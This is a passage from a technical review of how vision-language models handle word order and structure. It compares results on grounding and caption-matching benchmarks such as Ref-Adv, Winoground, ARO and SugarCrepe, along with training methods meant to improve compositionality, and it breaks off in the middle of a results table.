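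A model can sometimes reject expressions that have no target, even without training on them. Liu and colleagues (2019) gave 10,000 such expressions, set in the synthetic scenes of CLEVR-Ref+, to a system that translates each expression into a program. The system had not been trained on expressions without a target, but it marked no pixels in just over a quarter of the cases.

### Results by type of edit

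For its main score, FineCops-Ref gives a system the original expression and the altered one with the same photograph, then pools the boxes it returns for both. The pair counts as correct only if the box with the highest confidence comes from the original expression and overlaps the true target by more than half. The system does not have to refuse the altered expression. If its confidence were unrelated to which expression is valid, a system that always found the target would score 50%, and one that found it 73% of the time, as Qwen2-VL-7B does on the unaltered expressions, would score about 37%.

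These are the scores that Yang and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL-7B and for MM-GDINO-L, a detector that accepts free text:

| Edit | Qwen2-VL-7B, target's description changed | Qwen2-VL-7B, other part changed | MM-GDINO-L, target's description changed | MM-GDINO-L, other part changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 60.6% | 45.6% | 64.2% | 40.3% |
| Attribute replaced | 59.6% | 46.9% | 55.8% | 41.5% |
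| Relation replaced | 49.2% | 42.4% | 45.7% | 43.7% |
| Objects swapped | 49.1% | 47.0% | 53.0% | 48.2% |
| Attributes swapped | 50.9% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 37.7% |

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 9 points higher when the target's attribute was replaced with a new one than when the target swapped attributes with another object. A new attribute such as "green" may match nothing in the picture, and a system that only matches words can detect that. If a cup and a plate swap colours in the expression, "red", "white", "cup" and "plate" all still match something, so the system has to check which colour belongs to which object. Both scores come from the same system on the same task, so a general reluctance to reject expressions cannot easily explain the gap.

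Both systems also did worse when the edit left the target's own description unchanged. If the edit changes the plate from white to red in the text, a system that looks only for a red cup will assign both versions the same confidence. The swap figures in this column are rough because they appear to rest on only 122 attribute swaps and 166 object swaps.

Confidence is also an indirect measure for a model that writes coordinates as text. Yang and colleagues took it from the probabilities of the coordinate tokens, which depend on uncertainty about the edges of the box as well as about the phrase.

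Another risk is that swapped phrases sound wrong. "A saucer on the cup" is odd even without a picture, and a system could be less confident for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues tested this with a text-only grammar model. It rated the original expression higher 54.6% of the time before rewording and 50.2% afterwards, so little of that cue remained.

### Boxing the wrong noun

Rewording also unintentionally tested word order on expressions that do have a target. The templates always put the target first, but GPT-3.5, which was meant to preserve the meaning, often moved it, as in "Situated to the right of the white building lies this tree". A system that relied on the first noun would box the building instead of the tree. CogVLM, a multimodal language model from 2023, scored 71.2% on the templates and 64.7% on the reworded versions. Stilted phrasing could also account for part of the drop.

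Yang and colleagues noticed that systems often boxed another object mentioned in the expression, such as a house when the target was a giraffe. They had GPT-3.5 extract the target's noun and added a request to focus on it. This hint only identifies the head noun, which can already be found by parsing the expression.

On Ref-Adv (2020), the hint raised InternVL2.5-8B from 75.9% to 80.3% and CogVLM from 75.3% to 77.8%. Qwen2-VL-7B gained 1.1 points, from 79.8% to 80.9%. InternVL2.5-8B and CogVLM evidently failed on some rewrites because they misidentified the head noun. Qwen2-VL-7B seems to have identified it nearly every time it mattered, so its remaining errors must have other causes.

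The same experiments suggest how much syntax Ref-Adv (2020) requires. Yang and colleagues used a detector to separate images with one object of the target's category from images with several. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 85.8% on the first group, where a system can find the target from the head noun without following any relation, and 74.7% on the second. They do not give the group sizes, but the scores they report for each group and for the whole set imply that about 46% of the expressions fall into the first. This share is approximate because the detector's results matched the known labels in FineCops-Ref only two thirds of the time.

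### Hard distractors in one photograph

Ref-Adv (2026) uses one photograph per item. Dong and colleagues started with images from COCO and OpenImages that contain at least three objects in the target's category. They then looked for hard distractors, which match only part of the expression.

When asked only for a referring expression, GPT-4o tended to pile up details, any one of which might be enough to identify the object. The task was therefore split into two steps. In the first, GPT-4o saw the image with numbers printed on the candidate objects and chose the two most similar ones. It then listed features that separate this pair from the other objects and, in a second list, features that separate the two from each other. Half of the features in the second list had to be easy to notice and half hard to notice. In the second step, GPT-4o wrote expressions that each combined one feature from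 the first list with one from the second.

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on the floor and two on a sofa, one of them sitting and the other lying down. The expression for the sitting dog on the sofa could be "the dog on the sofa that is sitting". GPT-4o could also negate the distractor's feature and write "the dog on the sofa that is not lying down". If a dog on the floor is sitting too, neither location nor posture is enough on its own to identify the right dog.

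Three annotators checked each expression. They tried to find the target without help, then saw the correct box and judged whether the expression was correct and unambiguous and whether the image contained a hard distractor. An expression stayed only if all three approved it. Only 18.7% of GPT-4o's expressions passed, so it must have written around 21,000 to yield the 4,000 in the dataset. People wrote the remaining 1,000.

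The finished set has 5,000 expressions on 2,833 images, with an average of 11.5 words and 4.0 distractors per expression. About 21% of the expressions contain an explicit negation, compared with 1.4% in RefCOCOg. Dong and colleagues do not report a measure of human accuracy. The annotators' agreement is not one, because they could revise their judgment after seeing the answer.

This design defeats a system that checks only part of the description, but one that ignores syntax may still succeed. In the example, a word matcher that gave one point per match would choose correctly, because only the sitting dog on the sofa matches both "sofa" and "sitting". It would go wrong on "not lying down", because "lying" matches the hard distractor. Negation may therefore be the dataset's hardest test for word matching, but there are no separate scores for the expressions that contain it.

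### Scores and the number of distractors

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which scored 92.7% on RefCOCO, reached only 58.3% on Ref-Adv (2026), even when it reasoned first. GPT-4o scored highest on the full set, at 63.7%, but it chose among numbered marks. It had also written most of the expressions, so they probably describe differences it can detect.

A model that always narrowed the choice to the similar pair and then guessed would be right half the time, which could explain a score between 50% and 60%. Dong and colleagues observed that models often chose the hard distractor, but they do not say how often. If most errors were of this kind, Qwen2.5-VL-72B would be only slightly better than chance at using the second half of the description to tell the pair apart.

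They also broke down accuracy by the number of distractors. For the public subset of 1,142 expressions, Ref-Adv-s, the results for three models with reasoning are:

| Model | All | 2–3 distractors | 4–6 distractors | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.4% | 56.9% | 47.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67.1% | 69.6% | 65.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 56.6% |

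All three do clearly worse in the most crowded images, although the last column seems to cover only 129 expressions, which gives a standard error of more than 4 points. The effect is much smaller on the full set, where Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.1% with four to six distractors and 55.6% with seven or more, 2.7 points below its overall score. Dong and colleagues call the two sets of results consistent. Both show a drop, but the one in the subset is five times as large.

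If the full set is the better guide, the number of look-alikes matters less than how closely any one of them resembles the target. For example, if the target is one of two dogs on a sofa, three more dogs on the floor add little difficulty once a model has found the two on the sofa.

### Why the drop is not a measure of syntax

The drop in scores from RefCOCO to Ref-Adv (2026) reflects several kinds of failure. Some are visual. GPT-4o was instructed to include differences that are hard to notice, and a model that understands "the one with the slightly open mouth" may still be unable to see which mouth is open. Some targets are so small that a box around the right object can miss the overlap threshold. Other failures involve negation or how the parts of the description fit together. The shuffling results described earlier are relevant to the last kind, but even with the words shuffled, the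 models kept more than half of their gain from language.

A benchmark that sorts its items by type can separate these causes to some extent. GroundingME has 150 items in which the description depends mainly on the target's relation to other objects, and 204 in which the model has to tell apart similar objects by their appearance, parts, text or state. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the descriptions, and annotators corrected them and matched them to a category. These are results without step-by-step reasoning:

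| Model | Telling similar objects apart | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 44.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 75.0% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 69.6% | 62.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 59.8% | 72.7% |

Qwen3-VL's 32B version scored 30 points higher than the 2B version, the smallest, on similar objects and 50 points higher on relations. The 2B model often distinguished objects by fine differences but almost never found an object from its relations to others, so poor vision alone is unlikely to explain its failures on relations. By contrast, ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision did better on relations than on similar objects.

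The relation items still do not test syntax alone. Half the descriptions in GroundingME have 40 words or more, the typical target fills only about 1% of the image, and a model has to locate every object the description mentions. Li and colleagues also had annotators state explicitly which object is the target, which matters most in the relational descriptions. This makes the items fairer, but it also means a model no longer has to infer the target from word order.

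## Matching captions that use the same words in different orders

Word order is easier to isolate when a model matches captions to whole photographs instead of finding a box. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions. In one item the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Because the captions contain the same words, a model that only matches words gives them the same score for any photograph. Going by the first noun solves several of the rewritten expressions in Ref-Adv (2020), but it doesn't help here, because both photographs show plants and a lightbulb. The model has to use word order to determine which thing surrounds the other, then check that against the photograph.

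Four specialists in vision, language and linguistics wrote the captions by hand and searched the photo agency Getty Images for matching pictures. They could use a separate photograph for each caption, whereas a grounding test would have required a single picture showing both scenes, which is harder to find.

### Four ratings and three scores

A model rates how well each caption fits each photograph, which gives four ratings per item. Suppose a model produced these (the numbers are invented):

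| | Photograph of plants around a bulb | Photograph of a bulb around plants |
|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The text score measures whether the model picks the right caption for each photograph. Here it does, rating the right caption higher in both the first column (0.30 against 0.28) and the second (0.35 against 0.34). The image score measures whether the model picks the right photograph for each caption. Here it does not, because it rates the first caption higher for the wrong photograph (0.34 against 0.30). The group score requires both, so this item counts as wrong.

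A model that rated pairings at random would pass the text score 25% of the time, and likewise the image score, because each requires two correct comparisons with a 50% chance apiece. To pass the group score, the model must rate both correct pairings higher than both wrong ones. Any two of the four ratings could be the highest, which gives six possibilities, and only one is correct, so chance is 1/6, or 16.7%.

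A model that ignores word order does worse than chance. It gives both captions the same score on every photograph, and ties count as wrong, so it scores zero on all three measures. A model that is only slightly sensitive to order will often favour the same photograph for both captions, because two photographs usually differ far more than two arrangements of the same words. Weak sensitivity to order should therefore produce scores below chance, especially on images.

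### The first results

Thrush and colleagues tested a dozen kinds of model, including ViLBERT and CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images with their captions.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Random ratings | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| VinVL | 37.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| FLAVA | 32.3% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
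| ViLBERT | 23.8% | 7.3% | 4.8% |

VinVL had the best group score, but it was still below chance. Every model did better on text than on images, as one would expect if the photographs dominated the ratings.

ViLBERT's result is surprising because it lost only 1.1 points in grounding when Akula's group rewrote the expressions. The grounding version had also been trained on RefCOCOg, but the tasks differ too. A model can often find the object a rewritten expression refers to from the head noun alone, while Winoground requires it to use the relation the caption describes.

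### Items that need more than word order

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, labelled items by what makes them unusual, and only 171 of the 400 needed no label. In 38 items, a decisive detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background. The photograph is unusual in 56 items, and the caption is awkward or ungrammatical in 50, as in "the water rests below the sail". Some items require outside knowledge, such as the fact that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear is not. According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning of this sort.

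A few items are unusually easy because reordering the words changes their meanings as well as their roles, as when one caption contains an idiom like "fishing for compliments". This was the only group of items on which CLIP beat chance on all three scores. On the 38 items with hard-to-see details, its image and group scores were zero.

The models still did poorly on the 171 unlabelled items, so the extra difficulties alone do not explain the failure. Diwan and colleagues then tried to find where it arises. They wrote several paraphrases of each caption, such as "a person who looks at a cat on a screen" for "a human viewing a cat on a screen". They then tested whether a simple classifier could use the internal states of two older models to perfectly separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other. It could in 81% of cases for LXMERT and 85% for UNITER, compared with 11% and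 19% when the paraphrases were split into two groups at random.

These two models evidently encoded the difference between the captions. Yet adding the paraphrases' ratings to the original ones raised group scores by no more than a point. Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty may be connecting the text to the image rather than processing the text. The evidence is weaker for CLIP. The simple classifier could separate its representations of the paraphrases only 3.5% of the time, although a more flexible classifier beat chance by about 10 points. BERT showed a similar gap between the information it stored and the information it used.

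### A scoring rule that raised the results

By 2025 the best standard scores were far higher. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025) report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April. The best earlier result they cite is 58.75%, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. They rated each image and caption by the probability that GPT-4.1 would confirm that the image showed the caption. GPT-5 was already available, but they could not score it this way because it did not provide such probabilities. Newer models probably score higher.

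Zhu and colleagues argue that the standard group score underestimates what models can do. Their alternative, the group matching score, compares the total for the correct pairings with the total for the crossed pairings. In the lightbulb example, the correct pairings add up to 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 and the crossed pairings to 0.34 + 0.28 = 0.62, so the item counts as right, although it failed the group score with the same four ratings.

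The new rule works because each total includes each photograph once and each caption once. If a model rates one photograph highly whatever the caption, that bias raises both totals equally and cancels out. The comparison therefore measures whether the model rates the correct pairs higher than its general biases would predict.

Random ratings also pass this rule more often, half the time instead of one time in six, because two captions can be paired with two photographs in only two ways. To compare models fairly, we can assume that each one solves some share of the items and picks at random on the rest. Its matching score is then that share plus half of the remainder, so the share is twice the score minus 100%.

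| Model | Standard group score | Group matching score | Implied share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 20% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 7.3% | 61.8% | 24% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.3% | 67.0% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.8% | 91.4% | 83% |

SigLIP is a Google model similar to CLIP, and SmolVLM is a very small multimodal language model. Most of CLIP's rise from 7% to 60% comes from the higher chance level. Still, with 400 items, 60% is four standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so CLIP does respond to word order. The response is usually too small to overcome its bias toward one of the photographs.

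Zhu and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1's 91.4% is the first result above the human score of 85.5%. The comparison favours the model, because people's answers were scored under the stricter rule. People also saw one photograph with one caption at a time and said whether they matched, while the matching score assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the photographs. Thrush and colleagues expected much higher human scores if people could see both photographs and both captions together. In one item, a child looks at people "with the magnifying glass", and all ten workers said one caption matched both photographs, although the experts had assigned it to only one.

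Zhu and colleagues also show how to turn a good matching score into a good group score, by training the model on its own pairings until it rates them highest. Repeating this, starting with the most confident pairings, raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.0% to 72.5%. The procedure needs no correct answers, but it trains on the test items and requires knowing which captions and photographs belong to the same group. When they removed the grouping and had SigLIP-B16 match all the captions to all the photographs one to one, it got 44.4% right before this training.

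GPT-4.1 did much better on ColorSwap than on Winoground. ColorSwap has the same design, but its captions swap colour words between objects. GPT-4.1's standard group score on it was 91.1%, compared with 30.3% for SigLIP-B16. GPT-4.1 can therefore usually tell which colour belongs to which object, and much of its shortfall on Winoground may come from the other difficulties that Diwan and colleagues identified.

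Asking a model to choose in words introduces a different bias. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, turned 200 Winoground items into two-way choices for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller relative of the model in the shuffling tests. Its average accuracy was about 71% when it explained before answering and 72% when it answered first, compared with 50% by chance. But the order changed which captions it tended to get wrong. It found the photograph for 42.5% of the first captions and 82.5% of the second when it answered first, and for 71.5% and 55.5% when it explained first.

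These results only set an upper limit on the group score, which requires all four choices in an item to be right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could not have passed more than 42.5% of the items in one format or 55.5% in the other. An older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, picked the first photograph nearly every time, so it scored about 95% on the first captions and 1% on the second. The average of the two would have looked like random guessing.

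### Swapped relations, attributes and whole captions

Winoground has too few items to show which structures cause errors. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. Each case has only one photograph, and the model picks the caption that fits it.

| ARO test | Example of the choice | Chance | CLIP |
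|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "the horse is eating the grass" or "the grass is eating the horse" | 50% | 59% |
| Attribution | "the crouched cat and the open door" or "the open cat and the crouched door" | 50% | 62% |
| Order, COCO captions | The original or one of four rearrangements | 20% | 46% |
| Order, Flickr30k captions | The same | 20% | 59% |

On the order tests, CLIP picked the original caption two to three times as often as chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models have little or no preference for correctly ordered sentences, which is too strong for CLIP. Another model, BLIP, was much closer to chance on these tests but reached 88% on attribution.

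The strangest result is FLAVA's 24% on relations. A model that ignored word order would score about 50% on a choice between two captions. FLAVA rated the wrong caption higher about three times out of four, so word order did affect its ratings. It may have given higher ratings to captions in which a certain kind of noun comes first.

The models may also have chosen some correct captions by avoiding absurd ones. X-VLM, the best of the four models on relations, scored 86% on "on" but 52% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of". With "on", one order is usually absurd, since a cup can be on a table but a table is rarely on a cup, while both orders make sense with "left" and "right". The gap could also mean that X-VLM is bad at telling left from right. Left and right supply about 65% of the relation items but hardly affect the overall scores, which give each relation equal weight.

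### Why training may not reward attention to order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to how models like CLIP learn. In training, a model receives a batch of photographs with their captions and learns to rate each true pair above the mismatched ones. If a photograph shows a horse eating grass, the other captions in the batch will mostly be about kitchens, buses or tennis, so the words "horse" and "grass" are enough to identify the right caption. The model would need word order only if the batch also contained a caption with nearly the same words but a different meaning, which ordinary collections of photographs seldom provide.

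To test whether word order matters for matching captions to photographs, one paper shuffled every caption in COCO's test set and had models search for the caption of each photograph. CLIP's first choice was right for 50.3% of the photographs with normal captions and 34.1% with shuffled ones. BLIP's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 69.0%. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers, though the paper calls such losses marginal. Some of that loss may come from the text being odd, as with shuffled referring expressions.

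A model can quite often find the right caption among those of 5,000 photographs without any word order, so training on this kind of task does little to teach it word order. RefCOCOg has the same weakness, since CMN did nearly as well when trained on shuffled expressions. A model could therefore ignore order and still do well on such tasks, but CLIP's above-chance results on ARO mean that it does not ignore order completely.

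### A text-only shortcut in the tests themselves

ARO's caption choices have a flaw that Winoground avoids. The correct caption describes a real photograph, but the wrong one mechanically rearranges that caption's words, so a reader can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, showed how much this matters by giving the tests to two models that receive no image. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other rates grammar. On nine of ten existing tests, including those in ARO, these text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison.

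Although the order test was meant to expose one shortcut, a vision model could therefore approach a perfect score by another, learning to prefer fluent and sensible captions without comparing any of them with its photograph. Models trained on swapped captions are especially at risk of this, since they can learn to recognize the swaps by their oddness.

Preferring one caption regardless of the image does not help on Winoground, because each caption matches only one of the two photographs. A model that always picks the more fluent caption gets a text score of zero. Thrush and colleagues also tested whether models scored captions higher when a language model assigned them higher probability, and found a correlation close to zero for every model.

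Hsieh and colleagues removed the flaw in three steps. First, they had ChatGPT write the wrong captions and told it to keep them fluent and sensible. For a caption about a woman behind a fence looking at an elephant, a mechanical swap produces a fence standing behind a woman, whereas ChatGPT put the elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. People then checked each new caption against the photograph and discarded those that happened to be true.

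The last step balanced the remaining items. For each one, the researchers used the two text-only models to calculate how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the correct caption was than the wrong one. They then kept equal numbers of items with opposite differences. If the correct caption scored higher by a certain amount in 300 items and the wrong caption scored higher by the same amount in 120, they would keep 120 of each. They left out random shuffles, which are almost never fluent, and negated captions, because the word "not" would show which caption was wrong.

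The finished benchmark, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items. These are the best results among the 17 versions of CLIP:

| How the wrong caption differs | Best CLIP model | Text-only models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 97% | 49–50% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 88% | 50% | 99% |
| Relation replaced | 75% | 49–50% | 97% |
| Objects swapped | 67% | 49–50% | 99% |
| Attributes swapped | 75% | 49–50% | 100% |

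With the fluency cue gone, swaps remained much harder than replacing an object, as they were for referring expressions in FineCops-Ref.

The text-only models score 50% because Hsieh and colleagues selected the items to produce that score, but other clues may remain. For example, people wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model might learn to tell their styles apart. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they addressed only two kinds of bias, both of which people can easily interpret.

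Later results support their doubts about ARO. Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (2025), in *Long Story Short*, tested nine CLIP-type models on ARO and on SugarCrepe++, an extension of SugarCrepe that adds a second correct caption in different words. The DAC and DCI models, both trained with altered captions, scored between 89% and 96% on ARO's order tests, where CLIP scored 47% and 59%. On SugarCrepe++ they scored 44.0% and 51.3%, below CLIP's 53.3%. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between the two benchmarks was −0.37. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a high score on ARO does not guarantee a high score on SugarCrepe++.

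### From captions to boxes

Fluency cannot help a grounding system in the same way on RefCOCOg or either Ref-Adv set, because the system receives one expression and chooses among boxes, and the expression is equally fluent for all of them. People also checked the expressions in both Ref-Adv sets against the pictures, so neither set consists of absurd swaps. Fluency could help more on FineCops-Ref, which compares a system's confidence in two expressions, although rewording removed most of the fluency cue.

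Just as a model may guess the right caption from the text alone, a grounding model may guess the right box from the image alone, as CMN often did on RefCOCOg. Awkward wording can still distort a grounding test, but by making it harder, as it may have done with some of Winoground's captions.

Winoground's scoring rules also work well for grounding, because an original expression, its rewrite and their two targets form the same grid of four ratings as a Winoground item. Ordinary grounding accuracy tests half of what the image score requires, since the system picks a box for one expression at a time. If MAttNet rates one box much higher than the other for both expressions, it will fail on one of them even when the new wording shifts its ratings in the right direction. The group matching score would cancel out that bias. On Ref-Adv (2020), it could show whether MAttNet and CMN lost accuracy because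 they favored certain objects as targets or because their ratings did not respond to the rewording.

This would measure what information a system has picked up from the phrases, but not how useful the system is. Someone who asks a robot for a cup gives it only one phrase, so the robot has no second phrase, referring to something else, to compare it with. The rule also requires a score for each box, which a model that outputs coordinates does not directly provide.

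Findings about particular models transfer less well. CLIP condenses the caption into a single list of numbers before comparing it with the image, so that list has to preserve what surrounds what. A multimodal language model processes the words together with many separate pieces of the image, so it can relate individual words to individual regions. GPT-4.1's lead over CLIP is consistent with this difference, but joint processing is not enough by itself, since the tiny SmolVLM got the same group score as CLIP-B16.

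The text encoder matters too. Tran and Rossetto included a CLIP-type model that uses Llama 3, a large language model, to encode the query. Paraphrasing changed this model's search results less than the other models', but it consistently performed poorly on queries reduced to keywords or nouns, which suggests that it relied more on complete sentences. CLIP's weaknesses are therefore most relevant to grounding systems with a similar encoder, such as the small networks that Tomar trained on SigLIP2's output, and much less relevant to Qwen2.5-VL or its successors.

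## Changes in training and reasoning meant to make models use structure

If grounding models rely on lexical cues because their training rarely requires more, training that requires structure should help them. It should help more on adversarial sets such as Ref-Adv (2020) than on ordinary RefCOCOg expressions, where lexical cues are usually enough. A method that helps equally on both has probably improved the model in general rather than its use of structure.

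### A contrastive loss for ViLBERT

Akula and colleagues tried two ways of making ViLBERT more sensitive to structure. One was contrastive learning, in which a model learns from wrong pairings as well as right ones. Each training example consists of an image, an expression and the target's box. They drew a second example at random and swapped the two expressions, which gave two wrong pairings, each with the box from one example and the expression from the other.

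The model's loss on a pairing is high when the model considers that pairing unlikely. Training should therefore make the loss on the right pairing lower than the loss on a wrong one, by at least a chosen margin. The usual formula for this is called a hinge:

penalty = max(0, loss on right pairing − loss on wrong pairing + margin)

Suppose the right pairing has a loss of 0.5, the wrong pairing 0.6, and the margin is 0.2. The difference is 0.1, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.1. The penalty falls to zero once the difference reaches 0.2.

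The paper prints the margin with a minus sign. With a positive margin, the printed formula would let the model score the wrong pairing up to 0.2 higher than the correct one without penalty. The sign is probably a misprint, since the corresponding formula by Chen and colleagues has the usual plus sign.

Akula's group trained one version on the sum of the hinge losses over 64 wrong pairings and another on only the largest of those losses. Using only the largest loss concentrates training on the wrong pairing the model is worst at rejecting.

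Neither version uses reordered expressions. A randomly drawn expression usually describes something in another photograph, and a model can reject "a slice of pizza" for a picture of a bike without using word order. Taking the maximum selects harder cases, but only from the expressions drawn. The loss therefore does little to make ViLBERT learn word order.

| Version of ViLBERT | Test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) | Ref-Hard plus Ref-Adv |
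|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.6% | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 142.9 |
| Sum of hinges | 83.0% | 85.9% | 70.6% | 72.3% | 142.9 |
| Maximum of hinges | 82.7% | 86.6% | 70.5% | 73.4% | 143.8 |
| Joint training on relational questions | 84.3% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 147.7 |

The contrastive versions gained 1.4 and 2.5 points on the rewritten expressions and lost 0.6 and 0.9 on the whole test set. Akula and colleagues think the losses came from giving up biases that the training and test data share. (The second loss may not be real. The maximum version's scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard imply about 84% on the whole test set, slightly above the original ViLBERT.)

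The scores on Ref-Hard fit their explanation. With the sum of hinges, ViLBERT lost exactly as much on the original expressions as it gained on the rewrites. If it had become better at syntax, it should have improved on both, since telling the bike from the car takes the same skill in either direction. Only weakening its preference for RefCOCOg's usual targets would improve its score on the rewrites and lower it on the originals. The contrastive results are therefore some evidence of a shortcut, but the shortcut has more to do with which objects tend to be targets than with word order.

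### Joint training on relational questions

The other method trained ViLBERT to answer questions as well as to ground expressions. The questions came from GQA, a large dataset in which a program used scene graphs to generate questions about photographs. Akula and colleagues kept the 1.42 million questions that involve relations, such as "Is there a boy wearing a red hat standing next to yellow bus?" Training alternated between batches of questions and batches of referring expressions. The two tasks shared most of the network but had separate final layers.

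Joint training raised ViLBERT's accuracy on the rewrites by 3.0 points and on the whole test set by 0.7. Ordinary expressions leave less room for improvement, but the gains still differ as a share of errors: joint training removed about 10% of the errors on Ref-Adv, 6% on Ref-Hard and 2% on Ref-Easy. One would expect this pattern if the original model had relied on shortcuts and the questions had taught it to use structure.

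The control runs make this explanation doubtful. Akula and colleagues also tried VQA, a dataset of general questions about photographs that nobody had selected for relations. With each dataset, they tried joint training and plain transfer, in which the model learns the questions first and grounding afterwards. These are the scores on Ref-Adv (2020), where the original ViLBERT had 70.9%:

| Extra questions | Plain transfer | Joint training |
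|---|---|---|
| VQA | 73.0% | 70.8% |
| GQA, relational questions only | 70.8% | 73.9% |
| GQA, all questions | 70.4% | Not run |

Relational questions helped ViLBERT only when it trained on them alongside grounding. Training on them beforehand did not help, though it should have helped at least a little if they taught the model to use structure. VQA's general questions helped only when used beforehand, by 2.1 points. It is hard to see why the two kinds of question would differ in this way.

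Chance may explain part of the 3.0-point gain, which is the best of five attempts. The paper gives one score for each attempt, and the standard error of a score on Ref-Adv is between about 0.7 and 1.5 points. The six versions of ViLBERT, including the original, also rank almost identically on Ref-Adv and the ordinary RefCOCOg test set. The two that improved on Ref-Adv were the same two that improved on RefCOCOg, which suggests that they are better models in general. Still, both gained at least four times as many points on Ref-Adv as on RefCOCOg, so the results do not rule out some benefit specific to structure.

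### Harder wrong answers for Cops-Ref

Random wrong pairings are mostly easy to reject, so Chen and colleagues looked for harder ones when they trained MAttNet on Cops-Ref, the dataset that requires searching twelve extra photographs. MAttNet's normal training compares boxes and expressions only within one image, so it doesn't train the model to judge whether an expression fits a cat in one photograph better than a cat in another, as Cops-Ref requires.

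The new method, called hard-negative mining, adds wrong pairings from other images with targets of the same category. It also splits each expression into subject, location and relationship, as MAttNet does, and favours examples in which one of these parts is similar. For a cat resting on a towel, it might select another cat that is resting on something.

With all twelve extra photographs, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 33.8%. With only the right photograph, it barely changed, going from 77.9% to 78.4%. Chen and colleagues also tested simpler ways of choosing the wrong pairings:

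| Source of the added wrong pairings | All twelve extra photographs | Three with the target's category | Three with all the objects, related differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Any example | 27.6% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| Same category | 32.2% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Same category, similar part of the expression | 33.8% | 54.4% | 52.0% |

Random examples of the same category produced 5.9 of the 7.5 points, even though the gain was large among look-alikes and almost zero without them, which seems to match the shortcut diagnosis. Matching parts of the expression added only 1.6 points, and 0.6 on the photographs meant to test relations.

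Better use of structure should also have raised accuracy on the single photograph, where shuffling the words had reduced GroundeR's correct answers by almost a quarter. MAttNet seems mainly to have learned to compare similar objects across photographs. This is a real improvement and is needed for the test, but it is little evidence about the model's use of syntax.

### Training on swapped captions

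Word order matters in training only if a wrong example contains the same words as the right one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made such examples for NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that they trained further on COCO. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or phrases in each caption, so that a horse eating grass beside a drinking zebra becomes a zebra eating grass beside a drinking horse. The model is trained to rate each photograph's true caption above every other caption in the batch, including the swapped ones. The researchers also added similar photographs to each batch, which makes the unswapped captions harder to tell apart.

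In ARO's order tests, a model picks the original caption from among rearranged versions of it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% for COCO captions and from 59% to 91% for Flickr30k captions.

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, found that models trained on altered captions gave low scores to all altered captions, whether or not the meaning had changed. If a photograph shows brown grass, "blue grass" is false and "chestnut grass" is a harmless rewording, but such a model tends to give both low scores. The effect also carried over between types of edit, so models trained on swapped words gave low scores to captions with a replaced word, and vice versa.

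All the altered captions in the training data are wrong, so the loss always pushes their scores down. The model learns to penalize edits without learning which ones change the meaning. A grounding system trained this way might reject "next to the glass, the cup" because it resembles a rearrangement of "the cup next to the glass". The obvious remedy is to add rewordings that keep the meaning and label them as correct.

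### Masked words instead of swaps

In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) tried to improve CLIP without swapped captions. Their method, MACCO, hides the words for attributes and relations in a caption, such as "brown" or "pushing", and has the model fill them in using the photograph. It also hides the matching parts of the photograph and has the model reconstruct them from the caption. Additional losses keep the representations of the masked and complete versions related, and treat masked captions as weaker matches for the photograph.

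MACCO raised CLIP's average score on ARO's order tests by about 22 points. Li and colleagues also report results for NegCLIP and for a version of CLIP that they trained on COCO in the ordinary way, which helps separate the effect of each method from that of extra training:

| Test | Chance | CLIP | Ordinary training on COCO | NegCLIP | MACCO |
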